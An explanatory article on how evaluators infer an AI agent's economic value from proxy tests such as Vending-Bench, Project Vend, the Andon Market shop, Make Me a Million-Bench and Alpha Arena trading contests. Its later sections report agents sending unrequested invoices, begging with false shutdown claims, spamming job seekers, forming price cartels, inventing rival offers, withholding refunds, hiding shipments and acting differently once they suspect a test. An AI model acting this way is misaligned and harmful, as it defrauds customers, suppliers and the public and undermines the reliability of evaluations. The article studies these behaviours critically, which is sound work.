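# Choosing proxy evaluations for AI when earned money or created value cannot be tested directly

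## What is a proxy evaluation, and why can earned money or created value not simply be tested?

A proxy evaluation, or proxy, is a test whose score people use to infer a result that the test does not measure. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) use proxies when they want to know what a system would be worth economically, for instance whether it could run a profitable shop or do work that an employer now pays a person to do. These results take months or years to arrive and depend on much besides the AI. Researchers therefore give the system a smaller task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or managing a simulated vending machine, and infer the target outcome, the real-world result they care about, from the score.

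One well-known proposal would test for earned money directly instead of inferring it from a proxy. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the sum into $1 million. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI would have to devise an original product, draw up an e-commerce plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), a linguistics blog post, quotes a more concrete version from Bloomberg, in which the AI finds its manufacturer on a site like Alibaba and sells through Amazon or Walmart.com. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people define human-level AI, gives the time allowed as several months. Suleyman called the idea a modern Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 test,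 in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. He thought conversation revealed too little about what a system could plan and do, and he expected an AI to pass the new test within two years.

Whether Suleyman's test is a proxy depends on the question. For an investor who wants to know only whether this system can make $900,000 in this market, the test measures the target outcome directly. Suleyman offered it as a gauge of "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help, and he said that a pass would have seismic consequences for the world economy. The $1 million is a proxy for both the capability and the economic consequences. Language Log doubted that it is a good proxy for capability, since many capable people would refuse to play a product-development game or would play it badly, and people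 in other trades could just as well build the test around managing a lawsuit. Kenny Easwaran, a reader of the blog, replied that the test is about wealth and power instead, since anyone or anything that can reliably multiply money in this way will soon hold a lot of both, however intelligent it is.

The test also needs more than a language model, which by itself only produces text. To order goods and answer customers, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated steps. Model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. A score measures the whole agent. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional office work, GPT-5's win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points when it was prompted to check its own output, although the model had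 not changed. A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that evaluators can compare systems. Suleyman's idea was looser than that, but a related test now exists in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up businesses and compete for real profit.

### Earned money and created value

"Economic value" can mean either earned money or created value, which are easy to confuse in a test. Earned money is the price minus the seller's cost. Created value is what the work is worth to its users minus what it cost to produce. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a piece of work that is priced at $600 and costs the seller $50 to produce. The seller earns $550 and the buyer gains $400, so the created value is $950.

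If the buyer would pay at most *v* for work that costs the seller *c*, and the price is *p*, the seller earns *p* − *c* and the buyer gains *v* − *p*, for a total of *v* − *c*. The price determines how they share this total but doesn't change its size, as long as the sale still happens. A seller who talks the buyer up from $600 to $900 earns $300 more but creates no extra value. Created value also includes any harm or benefit to third parties, though this appears in neither the buyer's nor the seller's accounts.

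Earned money and created value differ most in cases of fraud. If the work in the example is worthless and the buyer pays $600 because the seller lied about it, the seller still earns $550, the buyer loses $600, and together they are $50 worse off. AI agents have already come close to this. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as they could. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for software audits that nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if the recipients had paid, a test that counts only money would have rated this a great success. Begging is a milder way to make money without producing anything. Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) reports on AI agents that asked people for $20, claimed that they would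 otherwise be shut down, and sometimes pretended to be children.

Free software shows the opposite gap. Suppose a programmer spends $5,000 worth of time on a program and gives it away, and 1,000 people use it who would each have paid $20. After subtracting the programmer's time, the program creates $15,000 of value, but the programmer loses $5,000. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, the same Qwen agent gave one developer a free audit of his code, and he wrote publicly that he found it useful. He had agreed to post about it in exchange for the audit, so his praise is weak evidence, but if he meant it, the agent created a little value there and earned nothing.

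A bank balance shows what a seller earned, but not what the work was worth to the buyer, which no ledger records. An evaluator who cares about created value must therefore estimate it some other way, even when the test takes place in a real market.

### Obstacles to a direct test

Even when evaluators want to know exactly how much money an AI earns, measuring it directly is difficult, first because it takes time. A year's profit takes a year to observe, and early figures are misleading. *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, The Decoder's article on a simulated software company built by Princeton researchers, reports that costs hit at once, revenue comes in on billing dates, and mistakes often surface only later, through cancellations or a damaged reputation. A three-day test therefore captures the spending but misses most of the revenue and the effects of mistakes. By the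 time a longer test ends, the product's maker may have already replaced it. Bottleneck Labs tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

Waiting also costs money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a real shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, or $270,000 in total. After about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model behind Luna had cost about as much to run. The trial had produced only one observation of one agent. Evaluators also differ in how they treat the cost of running the model.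 Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used around $2,800 of computing in 72 hours and spent only $360 on business transactions. The losses that Andon Labs published for its million-dollar benchmark leave computing out, as Faisal points out. Earned money is what the seller keeps after costs, so a profit figure that excludes computing overstates it.

A single venture also shows only one of a wide range of possible results. Another reader of Language Log asked how many failed products an AI would get before and after a one-hit wonder, and gave the example of gag gifts, almost all of which fail while the one that catches a trend makes a fortune. Suppose an agent with no commercial skill has a 2% chance of reaching $1 million by luck. If fifty people each try such an agent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and the public will hear about the success rather than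 the failures. A skilled agent with a 30% chance of reaching the goal would still fail most single trials. An evaluator who ran ten independent trials of each agent and required two successes would pass the skilled one about 85% of the time and the unskilled one less than 2% of the time. But ten trials of one agent tie up $1 million in seed money for several months.

Real results also vary widely. In Andon Labs' benchmark, the same Anthropic model ran five businesses with equal starting capital and time, and each lost between $95 and $503. The spread comes partly from the ideas the model chose and partly from chance, and five businesses are too few to tell how much each contributed.

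Attribution is harder still. An AI-run business's earnings also depend on its capital, its brand and the people around it, so the AI's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. We can observe only what happened. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent put in charge of a live phone app with 61 users. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent may have attracted those five users, or they may have joined anyway; finding out would require a second, identical app that nobody touched. Human help makes attribution harder too. Luna has two human employees, and some visitors presumably come because the press has written about the shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention from its staff.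 If one had, it would have been hard to separate the agent's contribution from the staff's.

Testing with real transactions can also harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, running on Grok 4.5, harvested about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent so much unwanted mail that a recipient started a public thread to complain. Luna's owners had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law. An evaluator can limit such harm by stopping the run or by setting rules in advance, but both interfere with the measurement. Bottleneck Labs halted runs once it saw what the agents were doing, so those runs have no result for the full period. Andon Labs set rules for its benchmark in advance, including a ban on cold outreach and a requirement to give easy refunds. These rules protect the public, but the score then reflects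 how an agent performs under restrictions that a less scrupulous owner would not impose.

The last obstacle would remain even if a test were quick, cheap, repeatable and harmless. A trial with one agent measures results in the market as it is before other sellers copy the agent. If the agent does well, thousands of sellers can give the same model the same instruction, and many of them will arrive at similar products and bid for the same advertisements. In the earlier example, competition might push the price from $600 down to $60. Each seller would then earn $10 a job instead of $550, while the created value would stay at $950, with nearly all of it going to the buyer. The first agent's profit would have been measured correctly but would have been a poor forecast of what sellers earn after the others enter. Created value would be a better forecast in this example, though it too would shrink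 if sellers produced more than buyers wanted.

### A test that stays silent until it is too late

Suleyman's version has a further weakness: because it is pass-or-fail, it gives no warning of progress below the threshold. An agent that turns $100,000 into $900,000 fails, and so does one that loses everything on the first day. Grace Kind's *A Simple Evaluation for Transformative AI* (2025) proposes a simpler version of the test and concedes that it has the same weakness. It would give an AI a public bitcoin address and internet access, and ask it to increase the balance within 24 hours. The test costs almost nothing to set up, and its result needs no interpretation. But Kind expects it to return null results "up until the point where it no longer matters", because by then AI would already be transforming society, and so calls it a conceptual goalpost more than a forecasting tool.

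Kind's test may set the bar too low to show that society is about to change, since its rules would count a phishing scam or a single $20 gift to a begging agent as a pass. Kind does suggest variants that require a minimum amount or ask the agent to make as much as possible. Recording the size of the gain would in principle help distinguish between agents, but only once they make gains of different sizes. In Andon Labs' trial, all fifteen businesses lost money, and the model with the smallest average loss had sold nothing.

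In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test", which *Unsocial Intelligence* describes alongside Suleyman's. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This avoids a pass-or-fail threshold, so an evaluator can track a rise from 3% to 5%. But somebody has to decide which jobs to count and what "acceptably" means, and in making those choices the evaluator is designing a proxy.

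### Can a test on a model tell us anything about the economy?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that such designs can work for economic questions. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) distinguished things that can be studied in a laboratory from things entangled with the complexity of the world, and put a model's economic impact in the second group. He wrote that predictions of that impact from tests on the model alone will often be "BS", because the impact depends heavily on what society is like and how people deploy the system, and both keep changing. He also worried that every arbitrary choice in a test gives its designer another chance to steer towards a preferred answer, so he argued that a rigorous test should be as simple as possible. Ngo presented these points as concerns, not as a settled conclusion.

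Ngo's criteria conflict when applied to money tests. Kind's bitcoin address is about as simple as a test can be and leaves the designer little room to cheat, but it doesn't meet Ngo's criterion that a test should give a signal across a wide range of ability, not only around one threshold. A broad set of priced office tasks gives such a signal, but the designer must make dozens of decisions about what to include and how to weight it.

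The GDPval paper by Patwardhan and colleagues makes the best-known case for testing models anyway, though not in reply to Ngo. The alternative is to wait for data on adoption rates, usage patterns and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. But electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Usage and growth figures are therefore lagging indicators, which change only after the effects one wanted to foresee. A capability test can show what models are able to do before firms adopt them, and its result is easier to attribute to the model.

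This is a good argument that early evidence is needed, but it doesn't show that a particular test supplies it. Ngo could cite the same history of slow adoption. If regulation and habit governed the spread of electricity, an observer in 1900 who measured only the technology would have learned little about when factories would gain from it. Patwardhan and colleagues claim only that capability tests help to assess economic relevance ahead of adoption, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of GDP. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first looks, and concerns how far evidence can connect a test score to a target outcome.

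Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, was supposed to measure coding ability. The newsletter article *BYOB* reports that OpenAI gave three leading models a task's identifier and a brief hint, and found that each could reproduce the original fix from memory, down to the variable names. A high score on those problems may therefore reflect recall, which is of little use to an employer who needs a new bug fixed in private code.

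Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome observed outside the test. To establish it, an evaluator needs both the score and the outcome for the same systems. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,514.70. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 per business in the company's real-money trial. Because the model versions and the businesses differ, these results do not prove that the simulation is a poor predictor, but they do show why a simulated balance cannot yet be treated as a forecast of real earnings.

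Coverage is the share of the relevant work that a test's tasks represent. GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations, but Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work, tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, and tasks that require people to communicate with each other. Such a benchmark can represent an accountant's spreadsheets well without including any of the phone calls needed to prepare them.

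## What happens when a model is given a real or simulated business to run?

A set of office tasks leaves out late deliveries, haggling and refund requests. Evaluators can include more of these by giving an agent a whole business to run. The score is then in dollars, which makes it look like the target outcome. Some of these businesses are simulated, and others sell real goods to real people. Andon Labs has worked on both kinds, often with related models, which makes a comparison possible.

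### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The business is deliberately simple. Emailing a supplier or setting a price is easy, so an agent that fails has probably lost track of what it was doing over a long period.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its vending machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. Most actions take between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning. It searches the web for wholesalers and writes to them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply the next day using facts about that company. The agent then orders goods, which reach its storage a few days later. A second agent stands in for a human helper and can restock the machine, collect cash and change prices.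 The main agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

A formula determines how much the simulated customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a level of base sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.20 is 10% above the reference, so sales fall by about 15%, to 8.5. The simulation then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of stock, adds random noise, and rounds the result to a whole number, capped at the stock in the machine.

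The agent's score is its final net worth, which includes its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job through a chat interface.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
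| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was more than twice the human's, but in one run it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four of five but had a much lower average. The average would matter to someone with a hundred machines, but someone with one machine and no savings would care more about the chance of a bad run. Five runs are too few to show which model is more likely to increase its net worth.

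The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person who had never seen the task and who played for five hours, enough for only 67 simulated days. o3-mini's runs lasted about 107 days, estimated by dividing the average day its sales stopped by the share of the run completed by then. By this rough estimate, the human gained about $5 a day and o3-mini about $4, so the order in the table partly reflects who played longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still ahead at about $14 a day. Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary much less from run to run than models' results, but their evidence is mainly the participant's own estimate that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

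Counting unsold goods toward net worth also affected the result. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods while older ones sat in storage, and the scoring rule counted the unsold goods at full cost, which a real owner might not recover.

Most collapses began when the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to restock that morning. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the restocking failed. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported a cybercrime to the FBI when the account was still being charged the $2 fee. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded $30,926.50 from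 a supplier and gave it one second to pay. One o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action in prose without calling the tool to perform it.

The agents probably didn't stop selling mainly because their memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory became full with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. That figure is based on nine model averages, so a modest effect is still possible. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

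### A full year, and competitors

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs kept the $500 and the $2 fee but fixed the length at one year and made cash the only score. Suppliers may now overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can write to demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs tells it that it will get no help and that only its final bank balance will count.

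In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, all below GPT-6 Astra's average of about $15,515, which was the best result at that point. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about $1,950 less than Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5, which had averaged $11,182, but that gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs prints beside the Opus 5 figure.

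Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and GPT-6 Astra made roughly a quarter of that. The best models now work steadily through all twelve months and find goods at good prices. In 2025 the test mostly measured whether agents stayed coherent, but differences among the top models now probably depend more on how well they bargain and buy.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. In the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 averaged more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each model ran alone,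 so the model that does better alone doesn't necessarily win against rivals. In September's four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three earned less than they had alone, with GPT-6 Sol's balance 27% lower.

Other researchers have since simulated online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border trading business. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending sites at several scales, lists these simulations and fairly objects that in all of them a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *CEO-Bench* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, partly addresses this. Its agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The Decoder reports that the researchers also let a simple fixed rule with no AI run the company, and it beat nearly all the models. This baseline shows how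 well an owner could score without any intelligence, which one human playing for five hours cannot show.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs tried the vending job with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes phase one, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, the agent had a notes tool, web search, control over prices, and a way to talk to customers through the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions were to make a profit and to avoid ordering far more than the machine could hold.

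The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. According to a later Anthropic post, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded it into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. For a time it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic credited it with finding suppliers of unusual goods that employees requested, but concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run the shop. The company thought there were clear ways to fix most of the failures, partly by changing how it set up the model and partly by using better models.

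Phase two changed many things at once. AllMind AI's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's report, lists newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5), a customer database, a view of the inventory and better web search. Two more agents joined, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius, and the business grew to three locations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, but that the AI agents running it still made legal errors and gave in to manipulation.

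The published figures don't show how large the profit was. One day brought in $408.75, about twice the target, and at one point the shop had taken $2,649.20 towards a third-quarter goal of $15,000. These are revenues, before subtracting the cost of goods, labour and computing. CalcSnippets, another secondary account, reports that discounts fell by roughly 80% after the CEO agent was introduced. That is the most specific evidence on what helped, since discounts had been a main cause of the losses. But the models, tools and supervisor were all new, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

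Adding a supervising agent was not enough to save one business from financial ruin. In December 2025, Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and a second agent above it as CEO. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in ruin.

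Humans did much of the work in these shops. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and they could pay Andon Labs' staff to place orders and restock. Charging for help is good accounting because the cost then appears in the agent's results, but the charges don't cover times when staff step in to prevent a mistake. The customers were also unusual, since people who work on AI have more reason than most to see what they can get an agent to do.

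### A shop with employees

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, opened to the public on 1 April 2026. Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs, interviewed about twenty applicants by video call and arranged for rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes early trouble with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. The excess stock included candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had not made a profit by mid-September, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

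One episode shows how hard it is to separate the agent's management from other people's. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the agent, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the problem continued for months. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed and carried out the decision. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna did not record an issue.

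Lukas Petersson, in an interview with Fortune (2026), described such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". In the dismissal case, that is true only in the narrow sense that Luna gave the answer. People decided to ask the question, and noticing problems is a large part of a manager's job. Employees also help the shop sell. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Market's profit therefore reflects the work of both Luna and people, and Andon Labs doesn't treat it as the main result. The founders told Observer that they want to learn what the agent can't handle and use that knowledge in better benchmarks.

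### Where the simulation was right and where it was wrong

Vending-Bench appeared in February 2025, four months before Anthropic published the results of phase one, so its first version can count as a forecast, though a poor one for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average net worth of $2,218 in the simulation, but its successor lost money in a real office. The newer model should have done better, if anything.

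The simulation was more useful for predicting the kinds of error agents make in a real business. Simulated agents lost track of which goods had arrived, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstocked in its best simulated run, and Luna bought too many candles. Haiku's legal threats and Claudius's claim about wearing a blue blazer also seem related, since in both cases the agent kept acting on a false belief about its situation.

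The first version of Vending-Bench used a formula to calculate demand from prices, so it could not predict the trouble caused by customers who ask for discounts or invent reasons to deserve them. Claudius's worst losses came from such requests. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 after watching its real machines, so these additions correct the benchmark and don't count as successful predictions.

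Even the corrected version fails, but in a different way. Claudius gave away too much, whereas Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Models may have become tougher in the year between the two tests, or a colleague who chats with the shopkeeper all day may be harder to refuse than a simulated stranger with a complaint. Running the same model in both settings would help separate these explanations.

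A bigger omission is the work of finding customers. In Vending-Bench, people already want drinks and snacks and walk past the machine every day. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs' trial with real money, agents had to think of something to sell and then find buyers. Faisal reports that each of the fifteen businesses had $1,000, 77 hours and no human help. Together they made twelve sales. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first without a sale, spent just $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten every competitor. In Vending-Bench, an idle agent pays $2 a day until it is bankrupt, so the ranking at least favours agents that trade.

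The agent in the simulation also gets no outside help, while people at the real shops restocked shelves, watched for broken rules and prompted the agent when it missed something. A simulated score could therefore underestimate how well the agent would run a business with good employees. Staff help could also make the real results overstate the agent's own ability.

Finally, a model may suspect that its business isn't real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model assumed it was a trap, and it treated complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct,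 since Andon Labs had written dishonest suppliers into the test.

The same model then ran five of the fifteen real businesses and, according to Andon Labs' page, made eleven of the twelve sales. It also lost an average of $203 per business, more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. The eleven sales suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can lower its score for reasons that have little to do with commercial ability, but they are too few to prove that the simulation underrated this model.

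After the dismissal at Andon Market, Andon Labs combined some of the strengths of real and simulated businesses by replaying the situation to seven leading models. The problem had come up in a real shop, so no designer had to invent it, and Andon Labs could compare the models on the same facts, which is never possible in a real shop. But a replay can test only a single decision, because nobody knows how the employee would have responded to a different manager.

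### Profit from lies and cartels

As models earned more in the simulation, several also cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year with about $8,000, well ahead of its rivals at the time. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. According to the business magazine Inc., the model also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then withheld it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

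Claude Opus 5 also made up competing offers. It agreed to truces with rivals and broke eleven of them, while its GPT competitor broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. The three models Andon Labs tested in September 2026 didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

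Vending-Bench results do not establish that dishonesty increases earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it and earned less, but its better behavior may not explain the lower earnings. At its highest setting, it also used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it did badly on another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench 2. Opus 5 broke the most truces in its Arena round but came second. To measure how dishonesty affects earnings, an evaluator would have to run one model many times with and without a firm instruction to deal honestly.

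Whether the score should include such profits depends on the target outcome, and it should exclude them if the target is created value. A withheld refund only moves $3.50 from the customer to the seller, but a cartel also reduces created value. Suppose water costs sellers $1 a bottle, and customers buy ten bottles a day at $2 but only six when a cartel raises the price to $3. The sellers' daily profit rises from $10 to $12, but created value falls by at least $4, because four customers who would have paid at least $2 for a bottle that costs $1 to supply now go without.

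As an estimate of what a business owner would earn, the balance is still too high. Real customers dispute charges, suppliers stop delivering when they aren't paid, and regulators fine cartels. A simulation without these consequences lets the agent keep money that a real owner might have to hand back, perhaps long after the year ends.

The score should include dishonest profits, though, when the purpose is to assess how dangerous an AI could be. Backlund and Petersson also meant Vending-Bench to test whether an AI can acquire capital, since many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on it. An evaluator with that worry wants to know how much an agent can get by any means, and excluding money from fraud would understate that amount.

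The cleanest solution is to publish the balance with a count of the violations, as Andon Labs' written reports partly do. Subtracting the dishonest gains is hard because an agent that could not invent a rival offer would have bargained some other way, and nobody knows what price it would have got. Conduct in a simulation is also uncertain evidence about conduct in a real shop. A model may lie more freely than it would to a person if it treats the simulation as a game, or less if it treats it as a test of its ethics.

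### Trading with real money

Financial markets seem to avoid many of these problems. The prices are real, the agent needs no employees, and buyers and sellers are always there. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the research lab Nof1, adds that models absorb fixed tests during training but can't have memorised next week's prices. Nof1 therefore started a contest called Alpha Arena to find out whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance.

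Season 1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Each of six models received $10,000 in real money and the same prompts. They traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire and allow bets larger than the trader's own funds. Before fees, one trader's gain on such a contract is another's loss, so a model could earn a large profit while creating little value.

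Four of the six AI models in a trading tournament lost heavily. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances: $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Their combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

The rankings changed so much in those two and a half weeks that ending the contest on a different day would have produced a different result. An early report by an author named Bruce showed Grok-4 and DeepSeek both up by nearly 40%, but Grok finished fifth, down 58%. A later snapshot in Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* showed DeepSeek up 46% and GPT-5 down 75%. DeepSeek ended only 5% up, and GPT-5 recovered from about $2,500 to more than $4,100.

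Season 1.5 followed within weeks. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions, with GPT-5.1 second. The Grok and GPT families had taken the last two places in season 1. Their newer versions may trade better, but the four competitions took place in the same two weeks, so one lucky view of the market could have made money in all of them.

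A short calculation shows how little such a contest can establish about skill. The Sharpe ratio is a trader's average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit would pay), divided by the volatility of the returns over a year. Write the average excess return as *μ* and the volatility as *σ*, so that the ratio is *μ*/*σ*. After *T* years of trading, the uncertainty in the measured average, its standard error, is *σ*/√*T*. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

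*t* ≈ *μ* / (*σ*/√*T*) = (*μ*/*σ*) × √*T*

The t-statistic is about the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the years observed. Statisticians often treat a value of 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a good record, reaches it after four years, since 1 × √4 = 2. A season of two and a half weeks is about 0.048 years, so the same trader's expected t-statistic after one season is about √0.048, or 0.22, and the trader has about a 41% chance of losing money. To reach 2 in a single season, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9.

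The formula assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and that volatility stays constant. Leveraged cryptocurrency has occasional huge moves, so the real situation is probably worse.

Having six contestants adds to the problem. Suppose none of them has any skill and each has a 40% chance of ending in profit. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one profits is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%, and the probability that at least two do is about 77%. Two winners out of six is close to what chance alone would produce. Qwen3 Max may have been skilled, but its 22% gain isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

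Checking the accounts every minute would add almost nothing to the estimate of the average return, because the total return over the season is the same however often one looks. More frequent readings do improve the estimate of volatility, and they show how each model behaves. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* notes that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were more inclined to bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did so. DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* points to differences in risk management and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. A contest of a few weeks can measure these habits far better than it can measure profitability.

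More independent bets would help. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 in each of about 83 unrelated markets would reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in two and a half weeks (0.048 years), because that provides as much evidence as four years in one market. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so adding more coins to the contest would provide much less independent evidence than adding unrelated markets.

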